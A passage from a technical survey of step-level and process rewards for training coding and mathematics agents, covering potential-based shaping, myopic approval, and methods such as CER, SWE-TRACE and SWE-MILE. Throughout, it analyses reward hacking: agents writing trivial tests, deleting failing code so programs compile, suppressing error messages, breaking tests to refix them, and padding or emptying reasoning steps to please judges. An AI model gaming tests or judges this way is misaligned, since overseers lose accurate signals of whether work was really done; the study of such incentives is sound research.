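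Hindsight has an advantage against single-step hacks because an overseer who sees where flattering advice leads is less likely to reward it. Other researchers have proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes for this reason. Farquhar and colleagues still consider foresight safer for future superhuman models when it is combined with other methods against single-step hacks.

### Predicting the final reward of a coding agent

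In Yao and colleagues' own method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), the judge scores an unfinished attempt against a written rubric. The rubric comes from test results, so CER doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table.

Before training, Yao and colleagues collect old attempts at each task, cut them off at the same point, and record each attempt's final test results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, compares the attempts and writes criteria that separate the successes from the failures. One criterion, for a bug in the web framework Django, is whether the agent handles a cache query that returns no rows without crashing or deleting a valid entry. The method keeps a new rubric only if it better predicts which of two attempts did better on the tests. A search then adjusts the rubric's weights to improve these predictions. The search raised accuracy from 66.4% to 72.9% on pairs it hadn't used,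 but those pairs came from the same attempts as the pairs it had used, so the gain on new attempts could be smaller.

During training, the policy makes eight attempts at each task, each lasting at most 40 turns. A cheaper judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores them against the rubric. It can read the agent's actions, the replies and the current changes to the code, but not later actions or the results of the official tests. An attempt's advantage is its score minus the mean of the eight scores.

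All the tokens in an attempt share this advantage, so CER doesn't reward individual steps. An early search gets credit for everything the agent does up to turn 40, and for the later success that the judge expects based on the rubric. This is close to M-step myopia with approval given after 40 steps. A 10-step hack can be completed within those 40 steps, and in 27.1% of the attempts the agent submitted its solution before the cut-off.

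Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on three different splits of SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | Issues solved in the test set |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 44.5% |
| Full attempts, rewarded by tests | 49.7% |
| First 40 steps only, rewarded by the tests at the end | 49.8% |
| CER | 51.6% |

CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training than full attempts did, not counting those spent on the old attempts and on writing rubrics. Its lead of 1.9 points is small, and the reported margins of error don't cover differences between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that the forecasts worked about as well as real test results than that they worked better.

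The judge's scores were only weakly related to the test results. Among 21,938 pairs in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed, the judge preferred the successful one 60.9% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew each unfinished attempt's exact chance of success would often pick the wrong one, because the less promising attempt sometimes succeeds while the other fails. If one attempt has a 60% chance of success and the other has 40%, the first is the successful one in only 69% of the pairs with different results (0.36 out of 0.36 + 0.16). Yao and colleagues add that the judge may make mistakes, or may value useful behaviour that the tests don't measure.

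CER also learned from groups where the tests gave no signal. In 43.8% of the sampled groups, all eight attempts would have ended the same way, but the scores still differed enough for CER to train on 83.3% of these groups. Its preferences there come from the criteria, which record what separated success from failure in the past, and not from the results of those attempts.

On one of the three splits, the trained model solved more of the test issues when the judge saw more of each attempt: 48.1% with a cut-off at 10 steps, 48.3% at 20, 49.8% at 30 and 52.7% at 40. The typical agent made its first edit at step 22 and began checking its edits at step 28, so the earlier cut-offs left the judge little besides exploration to assess. An overseer that has to approve each search separately has even less information.

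The scores are also hard to compare between different points in one attempt. When Yao and colleagues had a judge score each attempt on its own every 10 steps, the average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100. Each attempt's final result was the same whichever step was scored, and the scores became much worse predictions of those results. A developer who rewarded the agent for each increase in the score would partly be rewarding it for taking more steps. Yao and colleagues therefore say that CER in its current form is not suitable as a general process reward.

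They checked for two forms of reward hacking. The agent did not learn to submit its work early, and it rarely claimed success without running any program. Neither check would detect a series of edits that passes the tests without fixing the bug. If the old attempts contained such edits, they would have been listed among the successes given to GPT-5.6 Sol when it wrote the rubric. Because the criteria are in plain language, a developer could at least look for any that reward a hack and remove them before training.

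## What step rewards do to the best policy

In Contextual Early Reward, a judge's forecasts trained a coding agent about as well as real test results did. Step scores that worked like those forecasts would only provide the outcome signal more often, speeding up learning without changing which behaviour training favours. A theorem from 1999 shows that one kind of bonus leaves the favoured behaviour exactly the same. Whether other step rewards change it depends on how much weight they carry and which steps get the credit.

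### Bonuses that cancel out

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning, but it can teach an agent the wrong behavior. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, because part of every lap headed towards the goal.

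The slides include a simplified version in which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal raises the reward for a forward move to 2, while a backward move still gives −1. An agent can therefore gain 1 every two moves by going back and forth indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, such as an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

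$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the change in potential. A cyclist who gains 3 by approaching the goal loses 3 by riding back, so riding in circles earns no net bonus.

Over a complete attempt, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

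All attempts at a task begin in the same situation $s_0$. If the potential at the end is always 0, every attempt gets the same total bonus, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the bonus can't change which attempt has the highest total reward.

The proof applies this idea to each choice along the way. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best expected return available after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It equals the immediate reward $R$ plus the best return from the next situation:

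$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right]$$

This is the same equation for the task with the bonus, so the best return there is $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The potential $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action available in $s$, so the best action doesn't change. The same subtraction applies to the return of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

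Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy earn the most reward. Such a reward isn't always harmful, but it has no guarantee. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the original guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time, which is relevant to a judge that developers keep updating.

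### The test-writing agent with a bonus

The judge in the test-writing example gives thorough tests 0.6 and trivial tests 0.5. Suppose a developer uses these scores as potentials, with 0 at the start and end and $\gamma = 1$:

| Tests the agent writes | Bonus for the tests | Bonus for the code | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trivial | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

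The total rewards are the same as without a judge, so writing trivial tests still earns the most. The judge may affect how fast the agent learns, but scoring thorough tests higher doesn't change which policy is best, and inaccurate scores can't change it either.

Now suppose the developer multiplies the raw scores by a weight $w$ and adds them to the reward. Thorough tests earn $0.6w + 0.5$ and trivial tests earn $0.5w + 1.0$, so thorough tests earn more only when $w$ is greater than 5. At $w = 6$, thorough tests earn 4.1 and trivial tests earn 4.0.

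A large weight reduces the incentive for a two-step hack, but it also increases the reward for fooling the judge in one step. At $w = 6$, an undeserved 0.1 increase in the judge's score adds as much reward as passing another 60% of the tests.

The cancellation also depends on the potential at the end of an attempt. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for the quality of a model's reasoning as the potential. The score is 0 for the bare question but isn't reset to 0 after the response, so the bonuses add up to the score of the complete response. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover endings with different potentials, and a bonus of this kind can favour one correct response over another, although the paper presents the scheme as preserving the best policy.

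The theorem also assumes that training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. If training credited the choice of tests only with its own bonus, as MONA would, the same bonuses as in the table would lead the agent to write thorough tests instead.

This doesn't work if the potentials are accurate forecasts of the outcome, because then even a myopic agent writes trivial tests. Klassen suggests using such potentials, which approximate the best return the agent can still get, because they make learning easy.

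### Rewards the agent can collect repeatedly

Raw step scores can reward an agent more for unnecessary steps than for completing its task. Suppose a judge gives a coding agent 0.2 for every sensible-looking search, and training adds these scores to an outcome reward of 1 for fixing the bug. The agent can then earn 2 from ten unnecessary searches, twice the reward for the fix.

Rewarding only new progress removes this incentive. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rewards a coding agent for changes in a measure of progress, so rereading a file earns nothing more. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a repeatable reward for each step with one that the agent gets only the first time it meets a criterion.

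Step rewards can also make attempts too short. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability that a step is correct. This reward is never positive, so every uncertain step lowers the total. Ten steps that are each 90% likely to be correct receive about −1.05 in total, while two such steps receive −0.21. If the judge is equally confident in longer steps, the policy can increase its total reward by packing the same reasoning into fewer of them.

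In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed models favouring easy steps and also writing fewer steps. They trained a scoring model on mathematics solutions that people had labelled step by step, then used its scores as rewards. In one nine-step response with a wrong answer, the first four steps earned a total of 3.61 and the remaining five lowered it to 2.54, so the response would have earned more if it had stopped after the fourth step.

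The first three of those steps only planned the solution. When Cheng and colleagues credited each step with the sum of later rewards, training made the planning more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely. The model learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed almost immediately. In other cases, responses shrank to a single step or none.

Crediting each step with the lowest later score, rather than the sum of later scores, largely fixed this. A long run of easy steps no longer adds up to a large credit, and a bad step lowers the credit of the steps that led to it. With this change, training on step scores alone performed about as well as training on checked answers and took 30% as many training steps. Basing a tenth of the training signal on checked answers gave the best results with one of the base models.

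### Six ways a score enters the update

Developers can use the same score in at least six ways, which give the agent different incentives:

| Use of the score | Effect on the credit for a step | How the agent can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to the attempt's total | The step shares credit for every score in the attempt | Collect many high scores |
| Sum it over later steps | The step gets its own score and all later ones | Collect high scores and prepare for later ones |
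| Credit it only to its own step | The step gets only its own score | Make the current step look good |
| Use it as a potential | Bonuses cancel if training counts the whole attempt | Improve the outcome |
| Reweight the outcome advantage | The score makes the shared advantage larger or smaller | Reach a good outcome through steps the judge likes |
| Return it to the agent as text | No direct effect | Use the comments to improve the outcome |

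Adding step scores to the attempt's total favours the same policy as crediting each step only with the scores that arrive after the agent takes it. The second method is less noisy because it ignores earlier scores, which the step can't affect. Neither method is myopic, because both encourage the agent to take steps that raise later scores.

Crediting a score only to its own step is myopic, as in MONA, but a developer can combine this with an outcome reward that every step still shares. The choice of tests then gets credit for both the judge's score for the tests and the later reward for the code. Before any normalization, the comparison is again $0.6w + 0.5$ against $0.5w + 1.0$, so thorough tests still earn more only if the weight $w$ is above 5. The combination removes the incentive to set up high judge scores for later steps, but not the incentive to set up a high outcome reward.

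#### Reweighting an outcome

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* uses step scores to reweight the outcome advantage. Suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of +1.5 and two equally long steps, which the judge scores 0.9 and 0.3. Dividing each score by their average gives weights of 1.5 and 0.5, so the steps get +2.25 and +0.75. In a failed attempt with the same scores and an advantage of −0.5, the method swaps the weights, so the higher-scored step gets −0.25 and the lower-scored step gets −0.75.

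The outcome therefore always determines whether an update encourages or discourages a step, but the judge still affects which steps become more common. Suppose the step that scores 0.9 appears in all four attempts of a group, one attempt succeeds, and the step makes no difference to the result. Under plain GRPO, its advantages cancel (1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0). With the weights, they add up to 2.25 − 3 × 0.25 = +1.5, so training reinforces a useless step because the judge gave it a high score.

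The method is therefore partly myopic, although the outcome still counts towards every step. Its judge reads the whole attempt, so it can also use hindsight. In an experiment where agents repaired code that didn't compile, the weights raised the share of correct repairs from 48% to 53% and reduced the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0. The judge marks down repeated reading of the same files, which probably helped to shorten the attempts. The weights always average 1 over an attempt, so the agent also can't raise its average weight by adding steps.

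#### Feedback as text

A judge's comment can become part of what the agent reads before its next action, whether or not it directly affects the update. Zhang and colleagues mention RuscaRL, which gives a model a rubric as guidance while it works and also uses that rubric to calculate rewards.

When training rewards the agent for the whole attempt, actions taken before a judge's comment share credit for whatever the comment helps the agent achieve. If the judge knows the reference solution, the agent might learn to submit poor drafts that draw out useful hints. Training that credits each step only with its own reward would remove this incentive.

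### Step-wise Rubric Rewards

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines scores for individual steps with a shared outcome reward. This addresses the credit assignment problem in rubric rewards that give the whole answer a single score. When an AI judge checked 1,000 mathematics solutions for the paper, it marked 18.2% of the steps as wrong in solutions with correct answers, and 49.9% of the steps as correct in solutions with wrong answers.

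#### From criteria to advantages

To create the rubrics, GPT-5 first solves each problem several times. The researchers check the answers, and GPT-5 then writes criteria that separate the good solutions from the flawed ones. Most criteria describe a necessary piece of reasoning, while others describe a mistake to avoid or an especially good idea.

The policy writes its solution under numbered step headings. A judge reads the problem, the rubric, the complete solution and the final answer. For each criterion, the judge decides whether the solution meets it and which step the criterion belongs to. The required criteria are worth 0.8 in total, the good ideas are worth 1 in total, and making every listed mistake subtracts 1.

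Suppose a problem has four required criteria, worth 0.2 each, and one listed mistake. In three of four attempts, step 2 meets one required criterion and scores 0.2. In the fourth, step 2 makes the mistake and scores −1.0. The method normalizes these four scores the way GRPO normalizes outcome rewards, which gives the three good steps +0.58 each and the bad one −1.73.

The method normalizes the outcome reward separately and gives it to every token in the attempt. If all four attempts follow the required format but only one gets the right answer, the advantages for step 2 are:

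| Attempt | Final answer | Outcome part | Rubric part | Total for step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | +1.73 | +0.58 | +2.31 |
| 2 and 3 | Wrong | −0.58 | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Wrong | −0.58 | −1.73 | −2.31 |

(These figures use the paper's formula for the standard deviation, which divides by the number of attempts, while the earlier GRPO example divided by one less than that.) In attempts 2 and 3, the good step avoids the penalty for the wrong answer, but a step with no criterion attached would still get −0.58.

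Normalizing each step also limits padding. If every attempt includes the same good remark in step 2, it adds nothing to any attempt's advantage. An extra step that the judge scores in only one attempt gets no rubric reward either. However, comparing attempts step by step assumes that step 2 does similar work in each. That may often be true of short mathematics solutions, but a coding agent's second action might be a search in one attempt and an edit in another.

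Separating the two parts only keeps the rubric scores out of the baseline for the outcome reward. An attempt that fools the judge when the others don't still gets a positive rubric part, so Xie and colleagues overstate the effect when they argue that separation prevents an attempt from inflating its advantage by gaming the rubric.

#### Results

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and measured its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

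| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.4% |
| GRPO with outcome rewards | 58.5% |
| DAPO, a later variant of GRPO | 67.3% |
| Rubrics, one score per answer | 69.0% |
| Step-wise Rubric Rewards | 72.5% |
| The same, with a 4-billion-parameter judge | 71.0% |
| The same, with outcome and rubric merged | 72.1% |
| The same, without normalizing each step | 56.8% |

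Scoring steps separately improved results by about 3.6 points over a single rubric score, but by only 1.9 points with another judge, Qwen3-30B. Merging the outcome and the rubric worked almost as well as separating them, so the separation seems to matter little. Normalization is essential because, without it, criteria that every attempt met still produced large rewards, and the model learned to put all its reasoning into a single step.

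The model also got stuck revising its work less often after step-wise training than after training with single rubric scores. On one set of problems, Xie and colleagues classified 26.5% of responses as looping after step-wise training, compared with 48.1% after training with single scores. They blame the loops on a rubric score that rewards visible effort such as checking and self-correction. But by the same measure, 56.8% of the original model's responses already looped. The number of self-correction phrases per response is better evidence for their explanation. It rose from 0.9 to 25.4 with single scores and to 14.8 with step-wise scores.

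Gains were smaller in programming, where step-wise scores beat single rubric scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points on four benchmarks. DAPO still did better on one of them. In these tests, the model wrote complete solutions and didn't work as an agent with tools.

Only the rubric part of the method is myopic, since the final answer still affects the reward for every step. Each rubric score goes only to its own step, but the scores are not foresight approval, because the judge sees the whole solution before it scores any step and the rubric reflects which earlier attempts succeeded.

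### DeepSeek's objections to process rewards

In January 2025, DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts when developing R1. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning. It also had trouble telling whether a step was correct, because automatic labels might be unreliable and human labelling didn't scale. It thought that a learned model for step rewards inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining the model took extra computation and complicated the process.

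DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search. It also said its failures didn't prove the approach could never work. Its accounts of V3.2 and V4 still don't describe a judge scoring individual steps.

Steps are easier to define for agents, because each tool call and response provides a natural boundary. Xie and colleagues instead require headings, though they acknowledge that a policy can put several operations under one heading. Rubrics have also made steps easier to label, though the labels are imperfect. Xie and colleagues' judge and human annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether a solution met a criterion. When both assigned a criterion to a step, they chose the same step 80.7% of the time.

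Reward hacking remains the hardest objection to answer. Cheng and colleagues traced much of it to the way training summed the scores, which a developer can change without building a better judge. Another common defence is to tie step scores more closely to results. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) gives each step the reward

$$f_t = \alpha\, p_t + \beta\, \Delta_t$$

where $p_t$ is the quality of the step by itself, $\Delta_t$ is its estimated contribution to the final outcome, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A good step in a failed attempt gets a negative $\Delta_t$. This makes it harder to earn reward through steps that merely look good, but it also makes approval depend on the outcome, which can bring multi-step hacks back.

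## Judged steps in coding agents

Coding is convenient for comparing step rewards with outcome rewards because tests or a compiler can check the finished work. Between December 2025 and October 2026, several groups added learned or measured scores to these checks and reported the effects. Some of these scores apply to single actions, while others, though labeled "process," are a single number for a whole attempt.

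### A verdict on the whole attempt

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, trained the success predictor that Yao and colleagues later tested. It answers YES or NO, and the probability of YES relative to NO serves as a score between 0 and 1. The researchers labelled past attempts by their test results, and the model learned whatever distinguished successes from failures, without written criteria.

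During reinforcement learning, they added this score to a reward from the tests, which was 1 for a solved issue, 0 for an unsolved one and −0.5 if the agent didn't finish. The sum applied to the whole attempt, so a useful search got no credit of its own, but training could now tell two failed attempts apart. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained this way solved 54.8% of the issues, against 51.8% for one trained on the tests alone. Results on two other benchmarks show how much depends on the quality of the score:

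| Reward during training | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 21.0% | 15.0% |

A judge's success at picking the best of several finished attempts is weak evidence that it will work as a training reward. In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues used two reward models to choose among an agent's attempts, which improved its results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was steady with one model but collapsed with the other. The model that failed was worse at separating successes from failures overall, and its calibration error (the gap between its scores and the true success rates) was about three times as large. These flaws can matter more in training because it uses all the scores, whereas choosing the best attempt depends only on which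 score is highest.

### A "process" score for a finished attempt

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric-based process reward model that gives feedback on intermediate steps, but in training the model gives one score to each completed attempt. The term "process" still fits because the criteria cover how the agent worked as well as what it produced.

A separate model reads each issue, the code and the tests, then writes a rubric for that issue. It learned to write rubrics from examples by MiniMax 2.5, a Chinese open model. The criteria specify the files and functions the agent should find, the kind of change it should make and a reasonable number of steps. They also cover whether the agent avoided repeating checks needlessly.

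The scoring model learned from pairs of attempts. In some pairs, one attempt had passed the tests and the other had failed. In others, both were plausible and MiniMax 2.5 picked the one with the better process. The score therefore reflects both the likely test result and MiniMax 2.5's judgment of what makes a good process.

The reward combines the rubric score $s$ with the result of the tests:

$$R = \begin{cases} (1-m)\,s & \text{if the tests fail} \\ m + (1-m)\,s & \text{if the tests pass} \end{cases}$$

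Here $m$ is a constant between 0.5 and 1. If $m$ is 0.7, failed attempts get at most 0.3 and successful ones at least 0.7, so a failed attempt always scores below a successful one, however good its process.

That protection works only in groups that contain both successful and failed attempts. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's normalization cancels the factor $1-m$. For example, in a group of two failed attempts, rubric scores of 0.2 and 0.4 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. What the agent learns from such groups therefore depends only on the rubric. With plain GRPO, it would learn nothing from them, so they may account for much of the benefit. They are also where an agent could most easily learn to satisfy the rubric without getting closer to a fix.

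Han and colleagues compared the two rewards starting from the same models:

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Tests only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Tests and rubric score | 38.9% | 63.5% |

Compared with training on tests alone, adding the rubric score raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved by 2.7 percentage points for the small model and 2.4 for the large one, and cut the tokens used per issue by about a tenth. But training on tests alone made the small model worse than before training, so more than half of its gain came from avoiding that loss. The large model's gain amounts to 12 issues out of 500.

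Cui and colleagues, who developed SWE-MILE, later trained a SWE-TRACE agent as a baseline and also found a gain over GRPO, from 58.2% to 60.5%. They did not find the saving in tokens, as their SWE-TRACE agent wrote about 10% more than the GRPO agent and took slightly more turns.

After training, the scoring model does judge single actions. The agent proposes several next actions, the model scores the attempt so far with each one added, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. This raised the large model's result from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running complete attempts in parallel and choosing among them reached 69.9% and needed about three times as many executions in the environment. Like Christiano's Arthur, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval before anyone sees its result. But the scoring model, which acts as its overseer, was trained on comparisons of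 finished attempts, some of them sorted by whether they passed.

### Step scores on compiler errors

The reweighting method in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* scores each tool call during training. The agent repairs broken C and C++ code from a company's internal build system. The typical repository has more than 1,300 source files, and the typical reference repair changes three lines.

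These tasks have no tests, and a program that compiles may still be wrong, because the agent can delete the code that caused the error. The outcome reward is therefore 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.5 if it only compiles, and 1 if Kimi-K2.5, a model from Moonshot, also judges that the patch does the same thing as the reference repair. When the researchers rewarded compilation alone, the share of programs that compiled rose quickly and then fell, while the share of correct repairs stagnated. The 0.5 level had little effect on correctness, with 48.0% of repairs correct when it was included and 47.5% when it wasn't.

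Kimi-K2.5 also supplies the step scores. It reads the whole attempt and judges each tool call by its agreement with the reference repair, the same standard it applies to the finished patch. The researchers wrote one set of instructions for all tasks instead of having a model write a rubric for each. The judge penalizes repeated reading and gives extra credit for compiling the program. It scores only attempts that end in a program that compiles, so a good search that precedes a broken edit still receives the full penalty.

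Two training runs isolated the effect of the step scores. Both continued from the same partly trained model with the same outcome rewards, but only one used the step scores. On 400 test tasks, the run with step scores solved 36 that the other missed and missed 16 that the other solved. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks (p ≈ 0.006), but it could still reflect chance variation in training, since there was only one run of each kind.

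The same judge decided which repairs counted as correct in the evaluation, so a policy could have scored higher by learning what the judge accepts, without making better repairs. To check, people labelled 400 patches without knowing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 90% of the patches and with each other on 93%. The judge wrongly accepted 24 patches and wrongly rejected 16. Eleven of the wrongly accepted patches suppressed the error message without fixing its cause, a shortcut the reward should exclude. The judge was about equally lenient towards both runs, wrongly accepting 5 of 50 patches in one and 6 of 50 in the other, so leniency doesn't explain the gain. The audit covered only finished patches, so it didn't measure how often the judge scores a step correctly.

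Another experiment tested whether a much denser signal would work as well as one score per tool call. The researchers gave a copy of the model hints about the repair and penalized the agent, token by token, for departing from what the copy would write. The two versions they tried got only 36% and 35% of the repairs right, compared with 48% for the agent without the penalty. In one version, the agent learned to declare itself finished too early. Most tokens in a long attempt are file paths, formatting and explanation, so a signal spread evenly over all tokens gives little weight to the few decisions that matter. The gain from the step scores therefore seems to depend on which steps they credit.

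### Progress without a judge

Cui and colleagues avoided AI judges and measured progress directly. SWE-MILE uses two facts about each training task that the agent doesn't have: which files are relevant to the fix and which tests should pass at the end. From these it calculates a potential after every step:

$$\Phi_t = 0.05\,n_t + 0.2\,v_t$$

The first term measures navigation using $n_t$, the average score of the relevant files. A file scores 0.2 once its path appears in the agent's search results and 1 once the agent has read it. The second term measures verification using $v_t$, the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed, minus a penalty if it has broken any passing tests. To compute $v_t$, the training software repeats each edit in a second sandbox and runs the tests there while the agent keeps working. This adds only about two seconds to an attempt.

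The reward for a step is the change in potential, $r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$. The step's advantage combines it with the final result and a small share of later progress:

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + r_t + 0.2\sum_{u>t} 0.9^{\,u-t}\, r_u$$

The outcome part is the attempt's result, 1 or 0, minus the average result of the other attempts. A separate penalty applies to badly formatted tool calls. Each step gets full credit for its own progress but only partial credit for later progress, so the bonuses don't cancel as they do in the shaping theorem, and they can change which behaviour training favours.

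| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per issue (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.6% | 30.8% | 80 |
| GRPO, tests only | 58.2% | 33.9% | 114 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 36.6% | 117 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 82 |
| SWE-MILE without any progress reward | 59.4% | 34.7% | 116 |
| SWE-MILE without the test term | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96 |
| SWE-MILE without the file term | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87 |
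| SWE-MILE without the share of later progress | 61.4% | 38.3% | 94 |

SWE-bench Pro is a harder set of software issues. The fairest way to measure the effect of the step signal is to compare SWE-MILE with and without progress rewards, because the rest of the training is the same. With the rewards, the agent scores 4.4 points higher on one benchmark and 4.6 points higher on the other, and it takes about 30% fewer turns. Rewarding progress on the tests accounts for more of this improvement than rewarding progress in finding files.

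SWE-MILE also beat SWE-TRACE, by 3.3 and 2.7 points, but SWE-TRACE scores whole attempts and differs in other ways too, so the result doesn't prove that measurements are better than judges. SWE-MILE needs the relevant files and a good set of tests, so developers can't use it for a task such as writing a research report, which has neither.

#### Breaking tests in order to fix them

An agent rewarded for fixing tests might break some on purpose so that it can fix them. SWE-MILE, which trains agents to repair issues, deducts as much reward for breaking a test as it gives for fixing it, so an agent gains nothing by doing both.

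When agents write a whole repository from scratch, each passing test is worth 0.1, but a single step can earn credit for at most 3 tests and lose credit for at most 6. An agent that breaks 12 tests with one edit and then repairs them three at a time loses 0.6 and earns 0.3 four times, for a net gain of 0.6.

If each step got full credit for everything after it, training would make the destructive edit more common. In SWE-MILE, the edit gets −0.6 for itself and only about +0.19 as its share of the four repairs, so this part of its credit is −0.41. Limiting how far credit reaches back from later steps prevents a multi-step hack that the caps would otherwise allow. MONA relies on the same effect, although in SWE-MILE the final result still counts towards every step.

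### One bug fix, two sets of credit

A variant of the calendar bug shows how much the choice of system matters for a single action. Suppose the program is in C++ and no longer compiles because someone added a required argument to the leap-year function in leap.h. The reference fix corrects the call in calendar.cpp, the only file marked as relevant. None of the program's ten tests can run until it compiles. One of four attempts makes the repair, in five steps of equal length, and the other three end with code that doesn't compile.

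The table gives each step's credit as a multiple of the successful attempt's outcome advantage. The judge's scores are invented, and the rest follows from the two methods' formulas.

| Step | Judge's score | Credit with step scores from a judge | Credit in SWE-MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the function's name | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Open calendar.cpp | 0.6 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Open leap.h | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
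| Correct the call | 1.0 | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Compile the program | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods give the most credit to the edit. They disagree about reading leap.h, where the agent learns what the new argument is. A judge that follows the reasoning can rate this step above opening calendar.cpp. SWE-MILE doesn't count leap.h as a relevant file, so the step gets only a share of the credit for later progress, the same as reading an unrelated file at that point would have. Compiling changes neither the files nor the tests, so SWE-MILE gives it nothing extra, while the judge has instructions to favour it.

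Now suppose one attempt deletes the call instead of correcting it. The program compiles and passes nine of the ten tests, and the other three attempts still don't compile. In SWE-MILE, no attempt has succeeded, so every outcome advantage is zero, but the deletion gets +0.18 for the tests it fixed. With the judge, the attempt gets the half mark for compiling while the others get 0, so its outcome advantage is +1.5. The deletion still gets about +0.29 even if the judge scores it at only 0.1. Both methods reinforce the shortcut because no other attempt in the group did better.

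If one of the other attempts finds the real fix, the deletion gets −0.15 in SWE-MILE and about +0.05 with the judge. The judge's low score shrinks the reinforcement but can't turn it into a penalty, because the score only reweights the outcome.

### How often a step judge is right

The code-repair audit checked verdicts on patches. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured accuracy of 77.1% for a judge of single steps.

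Their model reads a programming problem and a faulty solution, then has to write a test with an input that makes the solution fail and the correct output for that input. A reference program checks both, so the trivial tests that MONA's ordinary agent learned to write would receive less reward here. The model analyses the bug, designs the input and predicts the output in one response without tools, so these three steps are reasoning rather than agent actions.

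To label a step, the researchers ran eight rollouts from that point and counted how many of the resulting tests were valid. In most cases, a step counted as good if the success rate was at least 90% of what it had been before the step. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged each step separately, and the researchers kept only the 42% of responses on which the two methods agreed about every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on these labels. The judge scores each step without any information about what follows, but it has learned from the labels which steps tend to end in success.

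People then checked the labels of 450 other steps and corrected 46. Against the corrected labels, the judge recognized 79% of the good steps. The published figures imply that it approved about a quarter of the bad ones.

Whether such a judge helps depends on when training uses its scores. Gan and colleagues normalized the rewards separately for each step and compared several rules for adding the judge's score to the outcome reward:

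| When the judge's score counts | Valid bug-exposing tests |
|---|---|
| Never | 25.2% |
| In every response | 23.3% |
| If the input exposes the bug or the output is correct | 24.0% |
| Only if both are true | 27.7% |

Rewarding every response for its step scores worked worse than using no judge. The model learned to keep the required headings and write almost nothing under them. In one example, the entire analysis of the bug was "Logical flaw." and the other sections were empty. The judge was trained on real reasoning and was unreliable on text like this.

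Counting the scores only in successful responses removes most of the incentive for empty reasoning, since the test has to work first. But the judge then gives no credit for good analysis in a failed response, and crediting such analysis was a large part of the reason for scoring steps. Giving each step separate credit also seems to matter. When the researchers instead gave the whole response the average of its step scores, the result was 24.7%. When they used the lowest step score, it was 26.8%.

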